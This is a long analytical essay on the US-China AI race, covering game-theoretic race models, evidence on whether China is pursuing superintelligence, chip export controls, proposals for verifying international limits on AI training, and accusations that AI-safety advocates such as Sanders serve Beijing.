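The problem with this defence is that μ measures the spread of possible capabilities, not one team's known lead. Both teams draw from the same range, so doubling μ doubles the best that either could do, whereas chip controls are supposed to lower China's range and leave America's unchanged. A fairer test gives one team a head start. With μ and e both at 0.5, a head start of 0.25 raises the favoured team's safety to 0.70 and its rival's to 0.55, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 35%, as the hawk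 would expect. But if enmity doubles at the same time, the safety levels fall to about 0.38 and 0.21, and the chance of disaster rises to about 68%, higher than the 50% with neither change.

Nobody has measured μ or e for the United States and China. The percentages are invented to show the direction of each effect, and some other choices would make the head start's effect the larger one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a lead in 2024 without using a formal model. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote, because the leader can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he assumed both that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump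 administration would want to. This doubt is also a fair objection to applying the formal model, because the leader in the model takes precautions out of fear of disaster, and a government that doesn't believe in the disaster would just keep its lead.

The lead may also be hard to hold. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures predate 2026, and in April Mahmood estimated that China was about seven months behind, which suggests that a gap has persisted. The leader could use seven months to do a good deal of testing.

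### What the model leaves out

The teams choose once and cannot make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that governments and developers could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and could then consider agreements that let everyone stop cutting corners at once. Hostility therefore does damage that s = μ/(2e) cannot capture, because it makes those agreements harder to reach. For a coalition that wants a prohibition on superintelligence, this may matter more than the effect on safety levels. Other theorists doubt that countries are stuck in a race at all. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that people who favour racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing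 is the better choice whatever the rival does. They reject this partly because racing makes the rival likelier to race as well. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks.)

The paper also doesn't model hostility above e = 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. People have expressed such views. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

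Enmity in the model measures how much worse a rival's victory would be than one's own, not how much one hates the rival. Someone who thinks victory for Silicon Valley would be nearly as bad as victory for Beijing has little reason to race, however much he loathes Beijing. Bannon, who talks of "technofeudalism", could be in this position, but the tech right could not, because its members think an American victory would be very good. A populist who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction has an enmity of 1, whatever he thinks of Sam Altman.

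The model also doesn't specify who the teams are. If they are companies, there are more than two. With μ and e at 0.5, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.2, giving an 80% chance of disaster, even if all of them were American. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though few of those could have been serious contenders.

### The security dilemma

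Unlike the teams in the model, states can start wars, and the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the standard account of how fear of each other can lead them to do so. In a 1978 article on the security dilemma, he described how the steps one state takes to protect itself often make others less safe, even if it means them no harm. The others respond by arming, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

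Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. AI clearly meets the second condition. A data centre that trains a tutoring program looks like one that trains a tool for breaking into power grids, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. It is less settled whether AI favours attackers. Some analysts fear that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave that enemy unable to retaliate after a nuclear strike. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence that tried this. Even if he is right, a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might act hastily in a crisis, or let computers make launch decisions so that it could still fire back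 after a first strike. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a contrary paper by Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, on how developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. This view is worth taking seriously partly because wars often begin when each side thinks it would win, and clearer knowledge of who is stronger can prevent them. In the 2013 model, though, clearer knowledge makes developers take more risks, so it could make war less likely while increasing the chance of losing control of an AI.

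In a 1976 book, Jervis also traced the disagreement between hawks and doves to different assumptions about the rival. Hawks typically assume it wants to expand, so they expect restraint to encourage it and threats to deter it. Doves assume it mostly wants to be safe, so they expect threats to frighten it into arming. Advice that suits one kind of rival is dangerous with the other, so whether hostility would slow an AI race or speed it up depends on what Beijing is trying to do.

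### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, thinks the American account of the race is badly wrong. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They wrote that most of the influential advisers in Beijing did not expect AGI soon, and that the top leaders wanted to spread AI through the economy and had not made AGI a national goal. They argued that American companies were racing each other to AGI, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

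Documents support much of this. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". It has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably need to do. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, found officials intent on AI that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers who compete "along other axes of progress". Some Chinese scholars think the Americans are making a mistake, and so have no reason to imitate them. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst.

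The claim about the story's origin is harder to prove. In a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer gives examples, mostly of American companies using China to argue against regulation or for government money. In 2017 Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But the story could be true even if American companies benefit from telling it, so their motives are weak evidence about Chinese companies.

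These critics are also a fairly small circle. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research that the Transformer article draws on, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for part of their case, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent critics would be. Some of their evidence is also thin. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI, but Zhipu's smaller funding doesn't show that it is less ambitious.

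Rendall and colleagues conclude more cautiously that China is not "obviously talking or behaving" as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. Their main argument, which does not depend on that conclusion, is that racing carries three dangers: America might lose, the contest might cause a war, or the winner might lose control of what it built, in which case both countries would lose. They add that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has loosened export controls to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also warn that if China is not racing now, American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

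Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, sets aside whether "arms race" is a good description and argues that scrapping safety rules to win it would not make a country more secure. He reasons that leads fade in months, good rules often help innovation, and unregulated AI gives adversaries new weapons and eventually risks systems that nobody can control. If each country drops its rules for fear of the other, both become more vulnerable.

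His article also contains some of the better evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh, because he finds similar thinking in Beijing. Xi called AI a "strategic technology" at a Politburo study session in April 2025 and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". This is race language written by Chinese people for a Chinese audience, but it describes a contest for technological power and doesn't mention superintelligence.

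The best evidence that China has joined the race to superintelligence concerns its companies, and most of it is recent. In October 2025, CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) drew attention to Alibaba's public embrace of AGI and superintelligence, which challenged the idea that China cares only about practical uses. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads AI development at the electronics company Xiaomi, told an audience including policymakers at a state-backed forum in March 2026 that there was already "an implementable and actionable path" to models that improve themselves. By November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by the blogger jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Many American researchers expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, so a company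 working on it can join the race without announcing that it has.

The same blogger has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. The Party, meanwhile, seems to be taking the danger more seriously. That month, an article in its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in a runaway cycle of self-improvement could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The article may not reflect official policy, and it did not call for slowing down. Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) had described Beijing dismissing Silicon Valley's extinction warnings as "fearmongering". Yet the newspaper's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

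Beall (2025) told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and the other to superintelligence. There is ample evidence for the commercial race. The public record now shows Chinese companies working on some of the key techniques for superintelligence, but no national programme to build it. A secret programme is possible, though it would need a large number of scarce chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim is better supported for the Chinese state than for Chinese industry, and it was better supported in 2025 than it is at the end of 2026.

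### From rhetoric to behaviour

Bannon's speeches could make an AI disaster more likely through their effect on China only if all three of the following happened. His rhetoric would have to change American policy, the policy would have to change how Beijing sees the United States, and that shift would have to change what developers build and how carefully they test it.

Talk about China can move American policy. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. The people who have done this most successfully are not populists. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025, with its goal of "global dominance", followed the priorities of investors and technology companies. The most important hawkish policy of the decade, the broad chip controls of October 2022, came from the Biden administration, and people worried about AI safety helped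 write it. Transformer traces the controls partly to officials who had passed through a Georgetown research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

The populists have had much less effect on policy. Congress has not passed Hawley's decoupling bill, nobody has imposed Bannon's quarantine, and the administration moved in the opposite direction on chip sales. Nearly everyone in Washington already calls China an adversary, so the populists probably add little by doing the same. That could change if they gained influence over the administration, or if safety advocates began repeating populist arguments to audiences that trust the advocates more than the populists.

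American policy does seem to affect opinion in Beijing, though the evidence is patchy. When the Action Plan came out, Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes how a hostile document from Washington weakened the case for caution in China. At the UN Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing "technological hegemony" and obstructing others' development, apparently in response to the chip controls. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, argues that American containment is fuelling Xi's plans. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which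 harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

Still, Xi told the Politburo to seize "the high ground" in core AI technologies in October 2018, four years before Biden's controls. American pressure may have added urgency to China's ambition but did not create it. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns Washington's actions and published policies, and none of it shows that a speech by Bannon changed Chinese officials' minds.

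How far Beijing's fears affect Chinese developers is the hardest part to check. In 2023 the government dropped a plan to license generative AI services in advance, and Reuters judged the final rules "far less onerous" than the draft. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, thinks lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over foreign rivals. The change is consistent with the theory that fear of losing a race leads governments to relax safety rules, but a desire for economic growth could also explain it. Beijing still kept its security assessments and its requirement that AI uphold "core socialist values". Abiri concedes that the government's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its motives from public statements and successive drafts.

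Chinese developers have reasons to work on self-improving models that don't depend on American hostility. They compete with one another for customers, and they can read what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Chow links the Chinese interest in self-improvement to a wish to close the gap with American laboratories, and that wish would exist even if Washington were friendly.

Hostility toward China could also increase risk-taking directly, without any response from Beijing. American developers might take more risks because they fear a Chinese victory, or because the government fears one and leaves them unregulated. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, and he supports tighter chip controls. According to the model, his company should be cutting corners. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic called for the option of a temporary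 global pause, as Chow reports, though some critics dismissed such warnings as marketing. Amodei may be willing to slow down because he thinks the danger is great, or because a pause that also binds China wouldn't put him at a disadvantage in the race.

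## What chip bans and decoupling do to a verified limit on AI

A pause that also binds China is worth little to Americans unless they can tell whether China is complying, and Beijing would want the same assurance about American companies. Many hawkish policies would make these checks easier or harder. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how the checks could work. Their draft treaty, written at MIRI, would start with the United States and China, each with a veto. They concede that neither government has the political will to sign it yet.

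### How inspectors could check a limit on training

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. More operations generally produce a more capable model, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft uses the amount of computation as a proxy for danger.

Governments would ban any training run above 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). They would also ban more than 10^23 operations of further training on models that existed when the treaty began. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have covered it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that they generally set lower thresholds than domestic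 laws do.

Verification would start at the factories that make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies a machine needed to make those processors. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make all of these processors, so inspectors could record everything that leaves those factories.

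Each country would then have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Private companies could still own the chips.

Inspectors would check the chips at registered sites against the register, and intelligence agencies would look for unregistered sites. Large sites are hard to hide because a single H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home.

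Finally, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions with an old one. One method is to limit the flow of data between groups of chips, since training across many groups requires a constant exchange of huge updates and answering questions requires little. Another is to have the owner log each job, so that inspectors can rerun a small part of it elsewhere and check whether the results match. Chips with built-in monitoring would be more convenient, but a government that owned today's chips could probably tamper with them. Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site until secure versions are ready, which they think may take two to five more years of development.

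The plan is weakest against improvements in training methods, which cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 4 × 10^22 operations could produce a model that once took 10^24. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violators, though Scher admits that catching them would be hard. The draft also assumes, based on a judgement from August 2025, that finished models are not yet good enough at AI research to be dangerous in themselves. But AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so inspectors would probably have to watch what finished models were doing too, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than spotting a new training run.

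### What hidden chips could do

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format the treaty uses for counting. If training uses about 40% of that capacity, each chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, and 10,000 chips would need less than three days.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Difficulty of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues |
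|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | Quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |

Scher and colleagues assume a higher speed, based on a less precise number format and 50% utilization, and calculate that 16 chips would need two years. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would need little more than a day.

A hidden cluster becomes worrying at around 1,000 chips. At 2025 prices they would cost about $31 million, which any government could afford, and someone could use them to train a model past the limit of 10^24 operations within a month, in a building that inspectors might never find. Breaking the limit once would not produce a superintelligence, since dozens of existing models took more than 10^24 operations to train. A large hidden cluster that ran for a long time would be more dangerous. In a year, 10,000 chips could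 perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, some 40 times what it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

### Export controls

The number of hidden chips in a country is its total chips multiplied by the share that inspectors miss. Export controls lower the total but can raise the share missed. Suppose China had a million AI chips and inspectors missed 1% of them, leaving 10,000 hidden. If controls halved the total but the share missed rose to 3%, China would have 15,000 hidden chips. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

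Smuggling could raise the share, because smugglers destroy the records a register would rely on. Chinese manufacturing is probably the larger problem in the long run. Inspectors could reconstruct past sales of Nvidia chips from records in Taiwan and California. They would need Chinese records and access to Chinese factories to count chips made in China, and Beijing could refuse both until it had built up a stock that nobody outside China had counted. The draft treaty would cover those factories only once China had signed it.

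American controls are only part of the reason China makes its own chips. In January 2026, Beijing changed its position and let three of its largest technology companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to a Washington Examiner photo caption based on Reuters reporting, but it also wanted to encourage domestic production. Chinese chipmaking would therefore probably continue if Washington dropped every control, though perhaps more slowly.

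Hawks can reply that controls on chipmaking machines directly slow China's own chip production. The draft treaty would also control these machines, and more tightly than chips. It presumes approval for chip sales between members, but a sale of the machines would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing. The reason for the difference is that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for much longer.

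Safety advocates also want export controls, but in a different form. The MIRI draft would normally deny chips to countries outside the treaty. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed chips that report their computing to an international agency, with controls on countries that stayed out. In both plans a country can get chips by accepting inspection. A ban that applies to China regardless of what it does gives Beijing no such reason to sign.

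The populists want that unconditional ban. Bannon's "No chips" at the Pro-Human Assembly made no exception for Nvidia's sales to China, and Hawley's decoupling bill would end them by law. Many others in Washington also want tighter controls. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference on Trump's September meeting with Xi amid a dispute over the controls. In November, senior members of both parties pressed for tighter limits after allegations involving Huang, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Talking Points Memo described growing hostility to Nvidia in Congress and many Republicans ready to support a bill.

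### The chip bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to check where their most advanced chips end up. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several methods, including audits at the buyer's site and "ping-based" checks. In a ping, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of it. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless another device answers in its place.

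A version of the bill that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August would have required location checks on exported chips within a year of enactment. The text posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June is more cautious and starts with a Commerce Department study of which methods could reliably show that someone had diverted a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association strongly opposes the bill and calls the technology "complex, costly, and unproven", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Nvidia has already developed technology that could meet some of the requirements, according to the same report.

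In July 2026 the bill was due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three. In early December Banks was still urging the Senate to pass export controls in the defence bill.

Of the hawks' policies, this one would probably help verification most. It would pay for technology that a treaty needs and help keep a register of chips accurate after the first count. But it covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would give Chinese inspectors no information about data centres in Texas and American inspectors none about chips made in China. Inspectors also couldn't tell from a chip's location what it is computing.

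The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to "countries of concern". The Senate passed it as part of the defence bill in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version had no similar provision, and negotiators left the act out of the final law that December. It was not among the three chip measures headed for the Senate bill in July 2026.

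The GAIN AI Act brought part of the coalition together. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, and American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to protect American industry, wrote a joint letter supporting it, according to ARI's *Senate passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Opponents replied that strict controls could drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers, according to Mondaq. If they are right, the act would make chips harder to count in other countries as well as in China. Otherwise it would have little effect on verification, because it would change who gets chips first without recording where they go.

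### Rented chips and free models

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. On 15 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) released a rule against this, which took effect four days later. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the rule works. Chip suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,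 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing power, or about 758 H100s. That is 47 times the MIRI draft's threshold for registration. At the speed assumed above, 758 chips could reach 10^24 operations in about 38 days. The rule could slow a large Chinese developer, but it would not enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

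The rule has the side effect of helping verification, because data-centre operators will have to know who their Chinese customers are and how much computing they use, and a treaty body would want the same records. But a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia trains its model in somebody else's data centre, in a country that might admit inspectors more readily than China would. If the rule succeeds, more of that training could move to China and onto Chinese chips.

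Hawks also want to restrict Chinese models that anyone can download, and House committee chairmen have proposed barring these models from federal work. Such a ban would hardly affect a limit on training, since the models already exist and the MIRI draft acknowledges that nobody can stop people from running them. Outside researchers can learn much about Chinese progress by testing the models, so a ban would ideally exempt government evaluators.

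### Chips in exchange for safety

If Beijing wants American chips, Washington could offer them in return for limits on dangerous AI. Patrick Dugan's "Big Beautiful Treaty" proposes something similar, combining exports from Taiwan with a safety pledge. Supporters of such a trade can also argue that inspectors can trace every Nvidia chip China buys openly, and that each one may replace a Chinese chip they can't trace.

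A hawk who expects Beijing to cheat would object that it could keep the chips and break the promise, so the trade would arm an enemy and secure nothing in return. If the promise came with no inspections, that objection would be hard to dispute.

Trading chips for inspections makes more sense. Scher compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and can still use nuclear power. Washington could sell chips in instalments and require each batch to go to a registered site. It could stop selling if inspectors were turned away, and because chips last only a few years, China would gradually lose much of what it had gained. Chipmaking machines would be far worse to trade, since China could keep using them long after the agreement collapsed.

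Even so, Washington may have less to offer than supporters think. It has already let Nvidia sell H200s, and it can bargain with that permission only if it is willing to withdraw it. Beijing's hesitation over those H200s suggests that it might not concede much to get more of them. The trade would also be unpopular in the United States. A Reagan Institute survey published on 3 December found that 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

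### Chinese inspectors in American data centres

A nationalist could accept the MIRI draft's provisions for monitoring China and still reject what it would allow China to do in the United States. Before an American company could start a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, inspectors from both countries would have to approve it in writing at the site. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from training a fairly small model. The company would have to report its code and training data, and Chinese officials might interview American researchers or work as auditors inside some American organisations. To someone who regards the Chinese Communist Party as an enemy, this would look like giving it authority over American industry.

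The objection is also about spying. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, generally favour cooperation but warn that inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware, vulnerabilities and security systems.

Scher and colleagues try to limit the danger. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building, and staff would supervise and log their access to training data. Military and intelligence sites could rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. But these exceptions would also apply in China, and a hawk would expect Beijing to call its most important data centres military.

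The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a less intrusive model. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile factories from outside and weigh or X-ray large vehicles as they left. Inspectors outside a data centre could measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic for clues about what the chips were doing, but Scher and colleagues think they would also need cameras, devices on the chips or people inside. The better those devices become, the fewer foreign inspectors a treaty would need, so a nationalist who dislikes inspectors has a reason to support government funding for the devices.

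### Research that rivals could share

Each side would have to trust the devices, which is easier if both helped to design them. Bucknall and colleagues examined whether such joint work would be safe in four areas of research: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and model evaluations. For each, they asked whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judged verification and protocols less risky than the other two.

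Verification is well suited to international cooperation because it mostly confirms what a country has already declared. A method for proving how much computation went into a training run doesn't make the next model better. The countries can also agree beforehand on what the method will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

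Joint work on verification still carries risks. A country could hide a flaw in the shared tools and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Work on devices built into chips might also require each side to reveal how its hardware works, which neither would do willingly.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for reporting one. They are fairly safe to work on together because both sides already know what goes into them, although governments sometimes shape international standards to favor their own companies. Shared infrastructure is riskier, since a rival could use the same computers and software to build more powerful AI. Evaluating an AI's weapons-related abilities can expose military secrets.

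Bucknall and colleagues compared risks and did not try to measure benefits, so their ranking doesn't show that joint work on verification would lead to an agreement. The Joint Verification Experiment is an encouraging precedent, because American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check limits on nuclear tests while their governments were still rivals. American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. A ban on joint research like the one in Hawley's bill could end much of that work, leaving each country to rely on checking tools that it built alone or that its rival designed.

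## The charge that slowing AI helps Beijing

Working with Chinese scientists is politically risky in the United States, because opponents can describe it as working for China. They make the same charge against people who have never dealt with a Chinese official and only want American companies to slow AI development.

The argument starts from the belief that the country that leads in AI will also lead in military and economic power. Congress can restrain a company in California but not one in Hangzhou. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that "any American slowdown would not be reciprocated" and that international rules tend to follow power. On this view, a limit that Washington adopts alone would strengthen Beijing, whatever its supporters intended.

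Some critics argue only that slowing AI would help China. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Sanders's proposed ban on new data centres "idiocy", saying it would give China an edge, Fox News reported. Others say that the people asking for limits are naive and Beijing is using them, or even that Beijing is behind their campaign. These claims about people's motives and contacts need separate evidence.

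### The Capitol panel

On 29 April 2026 Sanders hosted a discussion at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. His American-based guests were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The Chinese guests, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

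Sanders compared AI to "a runaway train with no brakes" and asked why countries had not negotiated a treaty, as they had for nuclear weapons. Pekingnology's transcript, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, shows that all four guests took the danger seriously. Tegmark put the risk that unregulated AI would end civilisation well above 20%, and Krueger put it above 50% if governments did nothing. Zeng said nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe, or a practical way to do it, though he hoped people might one day build an altruistic superintelligence.

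Krueger said the most common reply he hears to calls for a slowdown is "what about China?" He thought the United States had never seriously asked Beijing to stop. Tegmark argued that the two governments would not need to trust each other. Reagan and Gorbachev didn't trust each other, but each knew that the other did not want to die in a nuclear war. Tegmark reasoned that if whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it, neither government should want to build it or let anyone else build it.

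Xue called the idea of a US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative". He suggested that the two countries look for "safe zones" where their interests overlap, such as safety standards and technical protocols. Neither he nor Zeng asked the United States to stop building data centres or to slow down alone. But they did not say what China would give up, and a sceptic could fairly point out that Beijing would benefit if Americans stopped thinking of AI as a race.

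The criticism began before the event. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to letting foreigners advise on American rules, comparing it to asking Hugo Chávez for advice on running the economy, according to Domino Theory. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but found them overstated. He said Americans should discuss child safety and lost jobs, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party in those discussions".

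Conservative outlets went further. Stoll's Daily Wire article, *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, quoted Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, who said China was "desperate to use the left" to hold America back. Lonsdale found it hard to tell whether the left was on China's side or just naive. Joe Grogan, the former Trump adviser, wrote of Sanders in Townhall that one might wonder "whose side he's really on". His headline said Sanders was inviting "China's AI Czars to Washington", though neither of the two men it referred to had gone there. In mid-May, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) called Sanders a "useful idiot" and said Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through him.

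Sanders held his position, telling reporters that if Trump could meet with Xi, American scientists could meet with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

### Ties and direction

Xue and Zeng do have ties to the Chinese government, some of which Sanders described when he introduced them. Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, which the Ministry of Science and Technology backs, and Zeng is a member. Both also have posts outside the government, and Sanders introduced Xue as a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington and Zeng as a member of a United Nations advisory body on AI. Scholars in their position are unlikely to contradict Beijing in public on foreign policy, so listeners had good reason to discount what they said about China's intentions.

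Stoll also linked Tsinghua, but not Xue, to the 2018 hacking of Alaskan networks. Tsinghua is a large university, so the hacking is poor evidence about a professor of public policy there.

The claim that Beijing was directing Sanders has much less support. The Examiner cites the panel and Sanders's opposition to data centres, but no payment, instruction or private contact. The timing also counts against the claim. Sanders had proposed a moratorium in December 2025 and introduced a bill in March, before he held the panel, so he was inviting the Chinese scholars to support a view he already had.

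There is better evidence that people in China have tried to influence the American argument over data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. One group posed as Americans and posted complaints about data centres and electricity prices. According to *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026), OpenAI thought a private Chinese company was probably running this group for provincial government clients. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, said the debate already existed and "we didn't see any signs that they succeeded". OpenAI's low estimate of the campaign's effect is more believable because the company needs data centres and would gain if the public distrusted people who oppose them.

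The fullest case for Chinese influence comes from Sam Lyman, a former speechwriter for Bessent who is now head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute. He testified to a House subcommittee on 15 September, the day of the Pro-Human Assembly. He pointed out that Chinese state media warn Americans about the cost of data centres while Beijing pays up to half the energy bills of data centres in China. He also said the social media platform X had found about 200,000 suspected fake accounts from China, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). About 200 of them had posted against American data centres.

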